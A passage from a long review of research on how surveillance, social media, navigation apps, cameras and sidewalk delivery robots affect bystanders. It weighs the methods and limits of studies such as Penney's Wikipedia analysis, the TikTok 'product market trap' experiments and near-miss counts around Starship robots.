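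The dataveillance experiments also looked at people's own communication, which they could mostly change easily. Someone who does not want to comment online can stay silent, much as the canvasser can skip a house. The courier has no such choice, and none of these experiments recorded the subtler changes that researchers would have to look for in her case.

Participants were exposed only briefly, usually to a single notice or article, on top of the surveillance they already lived with. Festic and colleagues therefore think they underestimated chilling. Their control group was not free of dataveillance, and about 30% of Karpa's control group refused to answer even without a reminder. Experiments with reminders measure how much more people hold back when someone mentions surveillance. That could be much less than the total amount they hold back, and it could also be more than they hold back on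 an ordinary day, when nobody mentions it.

Detecting small losses would take much larger experiments. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, note that measured chilling effects tend to be small. The standard error of Karpa's main estimate was 0.9 points, so the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.5 points. To detect a one-point difference equally reliably, Karpa would have needed about 32,000 people. Comparing each person with herself, as the Swiss researchers did, takes far fewer people, but researchers must be able to switch the device on and off for the same people. They could do this with a doorbell's face recognition if they told visitors each time.

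### What it costs to stay off a platform

People can also lose out because everyone around them uses a product, even if nobody is watching them. Ruth has never opened her sister's platform, but if her friends plan their evenings there, she may not hear about the plans. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this kind of loss in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025).

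The researchers asked each student who used TikTok or Instagram how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks. They would then draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. Honesty was the best strategy, because a student who named too high a price might miss an offer she would have liked, and one who named too low a price might have to deactivate her account for less than she needed.

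The researchers then changed what would happen to the other participating students at the university. In one version, the researchers would also offer them money to quit. In another, all participating students would deactivate their accounts together, and each student said whether she would pay for this to happen or would need to be paid. The researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), summarises the average answers.

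| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Quitting while others are offered money to quit | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would pay $24 to have TikTok removed from her campus, and she would lose another $55 if she quit alone. Compared with life on a campus without TikTok, living among TikTok users without being one would therefore leave her $79 worse off over four weeks, while using TikTok reduces that loss to $24. The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss of $53 for someone who quits alone. The economists call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

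A student who quits TikTok does not get back the social life she would have had if nobody used it, just as quitting does not undo the privacy harm in Choi and colleagues' model.

This is a problem for experiments that randomise individuals. Suppose researchers pay randomly chosen students to leave TikTok and compare them with students who stay. The leavers will be $55 worse off, and the researchers might conclude that TikTok is worth $55 to each user. That is correct for one student deciding alone but wrong for the campus, because the comparison counts the harm of being left out as a benefit of using TikTok. A product therefore looks better in such a test if it does more harm to people who don't use it.

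The researchers also surveyed students who did not use the platforms, who are bystanders in the strict sense. Among them, 83% of those without TikTok and 56% of those without Instagram would have paid something for everyone else to deactivate their accounts. The 2023 draft of the paper puts the average at $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though its figures for users are a few dollars higher than those in the later version. The TikTok average is based on 304 students. The Instagram average is very uncertain because it is based on only 25, as nearly everyone used Instagram.

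A non-user might want TikTok gone for reasons other than being left out, such as disliking its owner or its videos. The researchers ran the same test on map apps to check whether students disliked technology in general or had misunderstood the questions. Only 5% would have preferred a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. The maps test cannot rule out a specific dislike of TikTok. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram but only 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

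The estimated size of the trap depends on how researchers ask about it. On TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on the platform when money was involved, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted to take a month's break together with other users. On Instagram, 46% put a negative value on the platform, while 57% said they would prefer a world without it.

The collective shutdown was also less certain than the individual payments, because it would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram experiment thought there was about a 45% chance of this happening. This uncertainty makes the answers less reliable, although students who thought the shutdown was more likely put an even lower value on the platform.

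Only 46% of active Instagram users agreed to take part. Among those who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share but not a majority. Some of the economists have also founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to spend time away from social media together, so they have an interest in the result.

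Bursztyn and colleagues expect older adults to care less about missing out than students do. They also point out that a company can attract users by making life worse for people who stay away, as when TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. Their experiment priced the removal of the whole platform, so it cannot show how much of the $79 comes from such features, how much from the recommender system, and how much from friends having moved their conversations. To separate these, researchers would have to change one feature for an entire campus, since changing it for a few students would leave the platform the same for everyone around them.

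## Before-and-after studies of deployed systems

Researchers can seldom change a feature for a whole campus, but companies and governments often change products for whole towns and countries. A natural experiment uses such a change, or a rollout that reaches some places before others, in place of random assignment. It can capture effects on people who never joined a study, including bystanders, and it usually measures what people did rather than what they said they would do.

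Suppose a street gets cameras in June, and the number of people who stop to chat there falls from 100 a day in May to 80 in July. Part of the drop may be due to July holidays. On a similar street without cameras, the number falls from 100 to 90 over the same period. Subtracting that drop of 10 from the first street's drop of 20 gives an estimated effect of 10 fewer people a day. This method, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that without the cameras both streets would have changed by the same amount.

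When researchers have many measurements of one place, they can use an interrupted time series instead. They fit a trend line to the months before the event and look for a jump or a change of slope afterwards. This method assumes that the trend would have continued without the event.

Either assumption can fail. Another event in the same month may affect the results, or places that adopt a product early may already be changing faster than the others. People who avoid the cameras may move their conversations to the comparison street, which makes the cameras' effect look larger than it was. A new way of counting can also create a jump in the data when nothing has changed on the street.

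### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The leaks are useful for studying chilling effects because the NSA had been collecting this data for years, and only public knowledge of it changed that month.

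Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether Wikipedia traffic changed after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance. He tracked monthly views of 48 English-language articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords monitored by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Using an interrupted time series analysis, he estimated an immediate drop of over 30%.

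The article on Hamas had a large influence on these results. It received 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were fighting, compared with about 72,000 in an average month. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward. Penney suggests that this reversal may reflect a long-term, possibly permanent, chilling effect. When he included the Hamas article, the change in trend was not statistically significant.

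English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views in June 2013, so at least part of the drop probably had nothing to do with terrorism. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers with articles about domestic security, such as those on government agencies. After he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, views of the terrorism articles fell 25% and views of the security articles fell 7%. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the two differ. If their errors are independent, the gap of 18 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, hardly changed, which is better evidence that readers were avoiding terrorism in particular.

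The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could not easily cause a sudden drop in one month, but it could cause a long decline, and it may have done so here. In Penney's own model, the 30 terrorism articles lost about 12,000 views a month after June 2013, and the 25 security articles lost about 9,000 a month from a similar level, although the security figure is very uncertain. The evidence for a lasting chill is therefore much weaker than the evidence for an immediate one.

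In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and the MIT economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the same period. They took 282 search terms from the Homeland Security list, from a list of personally embarrassing topics, and from Google's list of the year's top searches. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term on several measures, including how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. Marthews and Tucker then tracked weekly searches for the terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners through 2013.

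After the disclosures, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the searcher in trouble with the government fell by about 2 points relative to other terms, on an index that averaged 13. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 points elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall effect as roughly 10%, while Penney cites 5% for the same study. Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012 with a made-up event in early June and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to explain the result.

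Commenting on an early version of the research in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, the statistician Lumley (2014) noted that searches in other sensitive categories had fallen too. Either something other than fear of the NSA was involved, or people were also worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. In the 2015 version, searches that might cause trouble with a friend did not fall significantly in the United States, but they did fall in the other countries, so Lumley's question remains there. Google's published index also measures each term's popularity relative to all searches, so it can fall simply because people searched more for other things.

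*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which drew largely on Microsoft's data about American users, found little lasting change. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but were back to normal by the fifth week. Use of Tor, a tool that hides a person's location and browsing, rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks. The study measured people's interest in privacy and their efforts to protect it, whereas Penney measured avoidance. The study's results look like adaptation, but people could have stopped reading about subjects such as dirty bombs without ever looking up encryption.

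Commentators still cite the 2013 studies with more confidence than the data allow. In *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, Eddington (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, treats them as part of the proof that surveillance suppresses lawful speech and inquiry. Eddington also reports that the US government told its privacy watchdog it had "no reliable way" to assess whether one of its programmes had this effect. Based on the studies, sensitive reading and searching probably dropped immediately, but the size of the drop is uncertain and it may not have lasted.

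Both studies are about how internet users react to state surveillance, and the results may not carry over to a neighbour's camera. Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, gives the example of a driver who panics at the sight of a parked police car but hardly cares about mass data collection, because the police car signals interest in a particular person. By that reasoning, a visible doorbell camera might have a stronger effect than PRISM. But a householder cannot arrest anyone, which should make the effect weaker. We cannot tell from Wikipedia page views which of these factors matters more for doorbell cameras.

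### Whether cameras reduce crime or move it

In *Keeping More Neighborhoods Safe*, published by the doorbell company Ring, its founder Jamie Siminoff says that break-ins in a Los Angeles neighbourhood fell by 55% after a 2015 pilot put Ring devices on just 10% of homes.

If that is right, most of the benefit went to bystanders. Suppose the neighbourhood had 100 break-ins spread evenly over its homes, with 10 at homes that later got a doorbell and 90 at the rest. A 55% fall leaves 45 break-ins. Even if none of these were at homes with a doorbell, break-ins at the other homes would have halved, from 90 to 45.

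The evidence for the claim is poor. MIT Technology Review could not check it because Ring had not disclosed the exact test area or the comparison areas. The homes in the pilot were not a random sample. Wilshire Park, the pilot neighbourhood, had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years, so any benefit seems to have been short-lived. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the magazine that the sample was too small to distinguish an effect from random variation. For example, a small area that averages 10 break-ins over the length of a pilot could easily have between 4 and 16 by chance, and a 55% fall, to 4 or 5, would be within that range.

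Claims about safety still influence policy. Siminoff cited Ring's "enormous impact" on neighbourhood safety when he revived its police partnerships in 2025, according to WBUR (2025). Undark's *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?* (2023) describes a plan by the city council of Akron, Ohio, to give away 460 Ring doorbells in high-crime areas. About 6,800 residents were eligible, and participants had to hand over video if the police asked for it.

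If Akron had chosen its scheme's recipients by lot, researchers could have compared their homes with those of the other eligible residents. But if 2% of homes are burgled in a year, 460 homes would have only about nine burglaries, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. To measure the effect on neighbours, the city would have had to choose whole blocks by lot, because comparing individual homes misses any benefit to the house next door. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?*, a version of the Undark article, reports that researchers have barely studied the effect of doorbells on crime. *Mapping smart home vulnerabilities to cyber enabled crime*, from the British security research centre CREST, concludes that smart home technology is unlikely to have a significant effect on burglary overall, but that doorbells and smart locks have some influence because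 they are easy to notice.

Street cameras have been studied for much longer. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues covered 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. According to Scientific American, cameras reduced crime when staff actively monitored them, but not when they only recorded. A doorbell camera falls somewhere between the two. It alerts its owner, who may be at work and can't dispatch police.

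Crime that cameras push to the next street harms the people who live there and also distorts estimates of the cameras' effect. Suppose two adjacent neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, and both would have fallen to 90 without cameras. Cameras in one prevent five burglaries and push another five into the other, so the counts are 80 and 95. Difference in differences gives a reduction of 15, but the two neighbourhoods together have only five fewer burglaries than they would have had without cameras. A researcher who uses the next neighbourhood for comparison will therefore count the harm to bystanders as a benefit of the cameras.

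Careful studies measure crime in the surrounding area separately and use an area further away for comparison. In downtown Baltimore, the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, linked about 500 cameras to a fall of roughly 30 crimes a month, with little sign that crime had moved nearby. This is encouraging for people near monitored street cameras and suggests that displacement is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence about doorbells, which protect particular homes, so a burglar can choose a house without one.

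Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied the large-scale installation of street cameras in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities often install cameras because crime is rising, which can make cameras look useless or even harmful. To get around this, the researchers relied on an instrumental variable, something that affects how many cameras a city installs but should not affect crime in any other way. They used whether a city already had local camera manufacturers. Cities with denser camera networks had significantly steeper falls in crime, especially crime that is visible in public.

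The method works only if a local camera industry is connected with falling crime only through the cameras. Cities with such an industry may also have been growing richer or buying other police technology, which a study has to rule out. The cameras also belonged to a state with a large police force behind them, so the result is better evidence about monitored public networks than about a householder's device.

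### Lawful behaviour near cameras

Crime figures don't measure whether people stop lingering on a street or take another route home. But Ma and colleagues found that denser surveillance was associated with a greater sense of security, and that this led people to work longer hours. The cameras therefore changed the lawful behaviour of people who never chose them, which may be a benefit for someone who had been afraid to travel home late. Surveillance was also associated with greater satisfaction with the government, but this is harder to interpret because people under dense surveillance may be less willing to criticise the government in a survey, as Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan suggests.

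Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems. Officials bought more of the technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would have found more protest where there was more facial recognition. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. They conclude that the technology suppresses protest. However, the police may have broken up protests sooner or arrested the organisers, so the fall in unrest cannot be attributed purely to a chilling effect. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of a neighbour's camera in a democracy.

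These two studies do not measure footfall or lingering, and a study of doorbells that did would be difficult. It would need counts of passers-by from before the cameras arrived, but households install doorbells one at a time, on dates that only they know. People who avoid one street turn up on another, so the researchers would also need to count passers-by on nearby streets.

Ring may have created a natural experiment when it launched its face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in most of the United States in December 2025 but not in Illinois or Texas. Researchers could use canvassing records from towns on both sides of the Illinois border to compare the share of doors that volunteers skipped in the 2024 and 2026 election campaigns. If face recognition deters canvassers, skipping should have risen more on the side where Ring offers it. The effect would probably be hard to detect, because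 few owners may have turned the feature on and canvassers can't tell from looking at a doorbell whether it is on. A null result would therefore not prove that face recognition has no effect on people who know about it.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

The best-known before-and-after evidence on whether social media changes how users treat bystanders concerns refugees in Germany, who can be attacked whether or not they use Facebook. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied more than 3,000 anti-refugee incidents between 2015 and early 2017, ranging from vandalism to arson and assault.

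To track when hostile material was circulating, the economists counted weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration. To measure who was likely to see it, they estimated how many people in each municipality used that page. In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks increased more in municipalities with more AfD Facebook users than in otherwise similar ones with fewer.

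Comparing places within the same week accounts for anything that affected all of Germany equally, such as a rise in refugee arrivals. Comparing each place with itself over time accounts for its lasting characteristics, such as its size. The results could still arise because people in towns with many AfD supporters react more strongly to any news about refugees, including television coverage, and the party posts more when refugees are in the news.

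Müller and Schwarz used outages to test this. When Facebook or a local internet connection went down, the link between AfD posts and attacks disappeared, even though people could still watch television and read newspapers. This is strong evidence that online exposure played a part.

The test depends on rare events. Well under 1% of the combinations of municipality and week had an attack, and only some of those coincided with an internet outage. Local outages also cut off much more than Facebook, and they might have delayed reports of attacks. Because the study compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, it can't reliably estimate how many attacks Germany would have had without Facebook.

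The outage test also cannot separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of the rest of the platform, because an outage stops groups, event pages and private messages as well as the ranked feed. Showing posts in date order would have made little difference if the attackers had used Facebook mainly to find each other and agree on a time, but ranking would have mattered much more if the feed had shown inflammatory posts to people who would never have looked for them.

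*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) studied a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. After the law took effect, anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for every standard deviation of far-right social media use, roughly the gap between a place with average use and one with fairly high use. The law seems to have worked partly by making attacks harder to coordinate, and it did not change attitudes to refugees. The study is evidence that platforms can protect bystanders by removing posts, but it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

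Randomised studies have isolated the effects of ranking, though mostly on users. In late 2025, for example, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in Science that moving hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds on X changed how warmly they felt towards the other party by about 2 points out of 100. A small change in feeling across millions of users might matter a great deal to the people they meet, or it might not affect how users treat anyone.

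If a platform changed its ranking in some regions before others, without changing groups or messages, it would create a natural experiment that could help close this gap. Researchers could then compare hate crime reports across regions. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but users have to choose it. Users who choose it probably differ from those who don't, so comparing them would not show how ranking affects bystanders.

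### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps are a simpler case, because they mostly recommend routes. Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes no matter how many cars use it. A shortcut through a residential street takes 15 minutes when it is empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars that use it each hour. At first only local drivers know about the shortcut, and the 20 who use it each hour take 16 minutes.

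An app then starts sending other drivers down the short cut whenever it is faster, until it carries 100 cars an hour and also takes 20 minutes. The new drivers save nothing, the local drivers each lose four minutes, and the residents have five times as much traffic. Pigou used a similar example of two roads. In real life, diverted cars can also relieve the main road, which helps drivers who don't have the app, so a fair assessment would have to count that gain.

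Much of the evidence on such diversions comes from models. Jérôme Thai and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications*, simulated traffic in the Los Angeles area and found that wider use of routing apps put more traffic on local roads. A simulation can separate the effect of the apps from other influences on traffic, but its results depend on assumptions about how drivers without apps choose their routes.

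Evidence from real streets is weaker. Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours in January 2018, after complaints that apps were sending commuters through the town. A judge struck down the restrictions that August. The episode is good evidence that residents cared about the traffic, but it does not establish how much of it the apps had caused. Drivers looked for short cuts to the bridge long before they had smartphones, and ride-hailing and parcel deliveries were also growing as app use spread. Because that spread was gradual, there is no clear date when traffic should have jumped.

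If an app changed its routing rule on a known date to stop recommending certain residential streets, a city could install traffic counters on those streets and on the alternative routes some months beforehand. Most of the app's other features would stay the same, so a sudden fall in traffic on those streets would measure the effect of the rule change. The counters on the alternative routes would show whether the traffic had moved to other people's streets.

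## Street observation of people around robots and drones

Somebody has to watch or film the street to record reactions such as a pedestrian turning sideways to let a delivery robot through. Traffic counters would miss this, though they would detect cars that an app had sent down a side street. Most researchers who have watched or filmed people in this way studied sidewalk delivery robots, which move slowly enough to follow on foot.

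### Following, filming and counting

Some researchers fix cameras to poles beside a path, while others walk with a robot or wait for it at a café table. Walking with the robot gives a better view but may affect what people do. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, a study in Pittsburgh, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) avoided following the robots so that passers-by would not associate the researchers with them. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe walking alongside robots in Seoul throughout their working day, which let them interview people they had just observed, such as a woman handing out flyers who had told a robot to move along quickly.

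Researchers also have to decide what counts as a reaction. In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) used three categories. Veering is a sideways shift in someone's path, which he graded as minimal (under 1 metre), moderate (1 to 3 metres) or significant (over 3 metres). Stopping is a complete halt, and a speed adjustment is slowing down or hurrying.

Marohn applied these to 25 encounters with Serve Robotics' robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven people veered, five of them by less than a metre and two by more than three. Another five stopped or slowed down, and nine did not react noticeably. So 16 of the 25 people (64%) changed what they were doing. Elsewhere the paper gives 64% as the share with neutral reactions, which contradicts its own count and appears to be a mistake. With so few encounters, the true share who change what they are doing could plausibly be anywhere from 45%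 to 80%. Marohn also reports more veering on narrow sidewalks, as one would expect, but the figures for each width are based on only a few people.

### Near misses on a campus

Crashes are too rare for most road safety studies, so engineers often count near misses instead. One measure is post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a robot clears a patch of path at 12:00:03 and a student steps on it at 12:00:04, the post-encroachment time is one second. If the student had arrived a second earlier, the two might have collided.

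Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, used this measure at Northern Arizona University, where Starship has run robots since 2019. They filmed ten busy spots over five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video, mostly from mealtimes and class changes. They classed a gap of 1.5 seconds or less as a dangerous conflict, a gap of up to 3 seconds as a moderate conflict, and a gap of 3 to 5 seconds as a normal interaction. They ignored longer gaps.

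They found 201 encounters, 169 of them with pedestrians. Of those, 38 were dangerous conflicts, including 12 with a gap of zero. A gap of zero means that the robot and the person touched or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot, for example as they stepped over it.

Pedestrians took evasive action in 113 of the 169 encounters, swerving in 105 and stopping in only three. The report's percentages imply that the robots came to a complete stop in about a third of all encounters and rarely swerved, so the person usually walked round the robot.

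Most people on campus had no such encounter. If the reviewed hours of video were spread evenly over the ten sites, the average counts suggest that roughly 76,000 pedestrians and 3,000 robots passed the cameras. About one pedestrian in 450 and one robot in 18 would then have had an encounter. The layout of the paths seems to have mattered more than the size of the crowd. One site with 209 pedestrians every 15 minutes, a 19-foot-wide path and no junctions had no encounters. Another, with 61 pedestrians every 15 minutes and three junctions, had 55 encounters with pedestrians, although more than twice as many robots passed there.

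Gehrke and colleagues also modelled what made a conflict more severe. The odds of a more severe conflict were nearly six times as high when the robot reached the crossing point first. They were about half as high when the person and the robot were travelling in opposite directions, probably because the person could see the robot coming.

"Dangerous" seems too strong for some of these conflicts, because the thresholds come partly from research on cyclists and turning cars, whereas these robots travel at four miles per hour. When two reviewers' timings differed by less than a second, the researchers used the lower one, which pushed borderline cases into the more severe category. They also had no figures for pedestrians passing one another, who must often come within 1.5 seconds of each other on a crowded path. The study is good evidence that people swerve round robots, but it can't show that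 meeting a robot is riskier than meeting another pedestrian.

### The unpaid work of making way

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, studied what people were doing when a robot arrived, which a count of swerves leaves out. They recorded about 12 hours of video around Starship robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton in England, and Pelikan spent a week observing robots in Tallinn, Estonia. They replayed short clips many times to work out how each person had adjusted to the robot, but did not estimate how common each adjustment was.

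In one clip, two people walking side by side fall into single file and squeeze past a lamp post. In another, a pedestrian caught between a robot and a lamp post twists sideways and lifts their bag. Over ten seconds, a restaurant worker beside an open basement door pulls a trolley out of the way and waits for the robot to go before putting down a traffic cone.

Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work. The delivery depends on it, but it is unpaid and the customer never sees it. Most people in the videos took little notice of the robots. The researchers warn that "accommodation does not imply acceptance," though a company might take this lack of attention for approval.

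People are unlikely to complain about having to lift a bag, and few would remember it in a survey a week later. Video can also change how we interpret events that other records capture. In one clip, a window cleaner stops work to make room for a robot, which seems to slow down instead of hurrying through. The cleaner says "hurry up" and gives it a little kick. The Pittsburgh pilot's records list seven people kicking robots, but an entry like that would not show whether the person had first stopped work to let the robot pass.

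People sometimes accommodate robots in more hazardous ways. A pedestrian walking behind a robot almost fell over it when it braked suddenly for no visible reason. In Pittsburgh, a woman stepped into the street to keep her two barking dogs away from a robot. The robot also indirectly affected a cyclist, who had to swerve round her, and two pedestrians behind her, who slowed down.

Cheon and Shin spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul and found that people consistently gave way to robots, while the robots rarely gave way to people. When someone was in the way, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to pass, but it stayed silent when a banner, a parcel, a dog or another robot blocked its path. The robots had been on the streets for more than a year, so people were probably not giving way merely because the robots were new.

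Attitudes at the same site changed within a couple of hours. Office workers heading out to lunch tended to see the robot as a nuisance, but on the way back some patted it. People who worked on the street all day were mostly not bothered by it. A survey's results could therefore depend on whether the interviews took place before or after lunch.

Passers-by also rescue robots that get stuck. In Pittsburgh, one woman lifted a robot out of a crack, patted it and walked off smiling, while a man with a dog photographed a stuck robot and left it there. In an experiment in *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), researchers controlled the robots remotely, and passers-by helped 29 times in 15.5 hours. When robots got stuck in the snow in Tallinn, some online commenters objected that helpers were giving delivery companies free labour. Other people enjoy helping, and the robot's "HELP ME" message may encourage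 them.

In the Pittsburgh pilot, residents placed only nine orders. The operator, Kiwibot, simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters, so the robots people made way for were nearly always empty.

People lose very little time making way. If each of the 113 evasive moves in Arizona took two seconds, together they took less than four minutes in 187 hours of video. The burden is more serious for people who cannot easily step aside.

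### Wheelchair users, blind pedestrians and children

Weinberg and colleagues observed robots in Pittsburgh for 25 hours. A wheelchair user who met one on a crosswalk told them that she liked the robots and rated them 5 out of 5 for safety, because they stop and wait until the other person has moved. On a narrow sidewalk, the same behaviour can block the way. In a TikTok video analysed in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), an elderly woman on a mobility scooter has to stop and find a way round a robot, and a man steps off the sidewalk.

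The Pittsburgh team saw few people with canes, wheelchairs or other aids. People who use these aids may have been rare in those neighbourhoods, or they may have avoided the route. The organisers had also chosen wide sidewalks, and found much of one neighbourhood too difficult for the robots because its sidewalks were cracked or missing. The streets this left out are where a wheelchair user would have the least room to get past a robot. The Arizona study sorted people into pedestrians, cyclists and others, so it has no separate figures for disabled people.

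Blind pedestrians appear even less often in this research. Most of what researchers know about them comes from asking them, as in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), which reports accessibility, safety and privacy problems with mobile robots. Observing blind pedestrians would be especially useful because nearly all the ways people in the videos accommodate robots depend on seeing the robot early and guessing where it will go. Starship's robots chirp when they are close to someone, but Gehrke and colleagues worry that in busy places the sound may come too late for cyclists and wheelchair users.

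Children tend to walk towards the robots. In Pittsburgh, a mother and four children gathered round a robot for more than a minute, leaving less room for anyone else, and the mother had to call the children away repeatedly. Two boys pushed another robot about two feet, then ran to block a different one. Studies probably understate how often this happens, because researchers are reluctant to film children, and Pelikan and colleagues avoided it on principle.

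### Short visits and the presence of a camera

Short visits miss rare events. Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near collisions, but the pilot's records for the six months include one collision with a vehicle and another with a seated café customer. Many of the people they observed were also meeting a robot for the first time, so some of the staring and photographing would presumably wear off. The observations from Seoul and the Arizona campus are better evidence of everyday life with robots, though students are younger and fitter than most of the public.

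Online videos cover many more places but are a biased sample. The TikTok study analysed 117 videos, in which 20 people changed their path for a robot and eight stopped. Thirteen of 14 robots that could not continue on their own got help. But the researchers had searched for delivery robots with the words "lost" and "why", which favours robots in trouble. All seven people who pushed a stuck robot were filming or knew they were being filmed. People who don't help, like the man in Pittsburgh who left a stuck robot where it was, would have little reason to post a video of it.

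These studies also began after the robots had arrived, so they can't support a before-and-after comparison. People already stepped around pushchairs, bins and each other, and the videos don't show how much the robots added to this or whether anyone had switched to another path to avoid them.

### Robotaxis, security robots and drones

There is much less observation of people around other machines. The closest work on robotaxis concerns the "halting problem", in which a machine stops and people can't tell whether it is giving way or stuck. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. One robot stopped in front of a mother and child for a few seconds. When they walked round it, it moved into their new path, and the mother pulled the child almost into a run to get past.

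Earlier research on social media videos, which Brown and colleagues summarise, found that self-driving cars cause similar stand-offs with other drivers. Studies of pedestrians sometimes use a substitute for a driverless car. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) analysed 5.6 hours of video from a vehicle capable of automated driving, but a person drove it throughout. Pedestrians may behave differently when they can see a driver. A robotaxi version of the Arizona study would need fixed cameras at crossings that both robotaxis and ordinary cars use, to compare how long people wait before stepping out.

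*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that security robots already patrol some parking lots and pedestrian malls, but that study relied on interviews and workshops. Researchers could test whether people linger less where a security robot patrols by counting how many people sit down, and for how long, on days with and without the robot. This would test chilling effects more directly than a study of delivery robots could, because a security robot is there to watch people.

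Drone researchers have mostly asked people about their concerns. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), for example, cites a finding that hidden operators and inconspicuous recording make bystanders more worried. People's behavior is difficult to observe because someone who dislikes a drone overhead may go indoors or close the curtains, out of a researcher's sight. The drone's pilot may have the best view of this reaction but has no reason to record it.

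A study of live-streaming on phones, *An Exploration of User and Bystander Attitudes About Mobile Live-Streaming Video* (2019), comes closer to observing people under a camera. The researchers pretended to live-stream at a gathering of football fans before a match while a colleague filmed reactions from a distance. At least two hours before the match, they had put up notices warning that they would be recording. People who objected could park or walk elsewhere, so the study may have missed those who minded cameras most.

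## Surveys and interviews with bystanders

With a questionnaire, researchers can reach the football fan who saw the notice about filming and parked somewhere else, and ask him why. But surveys often mix up what people dislike, what they say they would do, and what they have already done.

Surveys of bystanders mostly cover dislike, sometimes intentions and rarely past actions. A canvasser who dislikes doorbell cameras may still knock on every door. If she says she would skip a house with a camera, she is predicting her own behaviour, perhaps in a situation she has never faced. If she says she skipped three such houses last Saturday, that is evidence of a chilling effect, as far as her memory and honesty can be trusted.

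### Camera glasses

*Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) reports a survey of 2,128 adults, commissioned by the French regulator CNIL and conducted online between 22 and 29 January 2026, with quotas to match the French population. Of those surveyed, 67% agreed that camera glasses are a problem for people's privacy, while 14% disagreed. The Polish data protection authority has since put CNIL's figure in a leaflet, writing that 67% believe the glasses "pose a threat to privacy".

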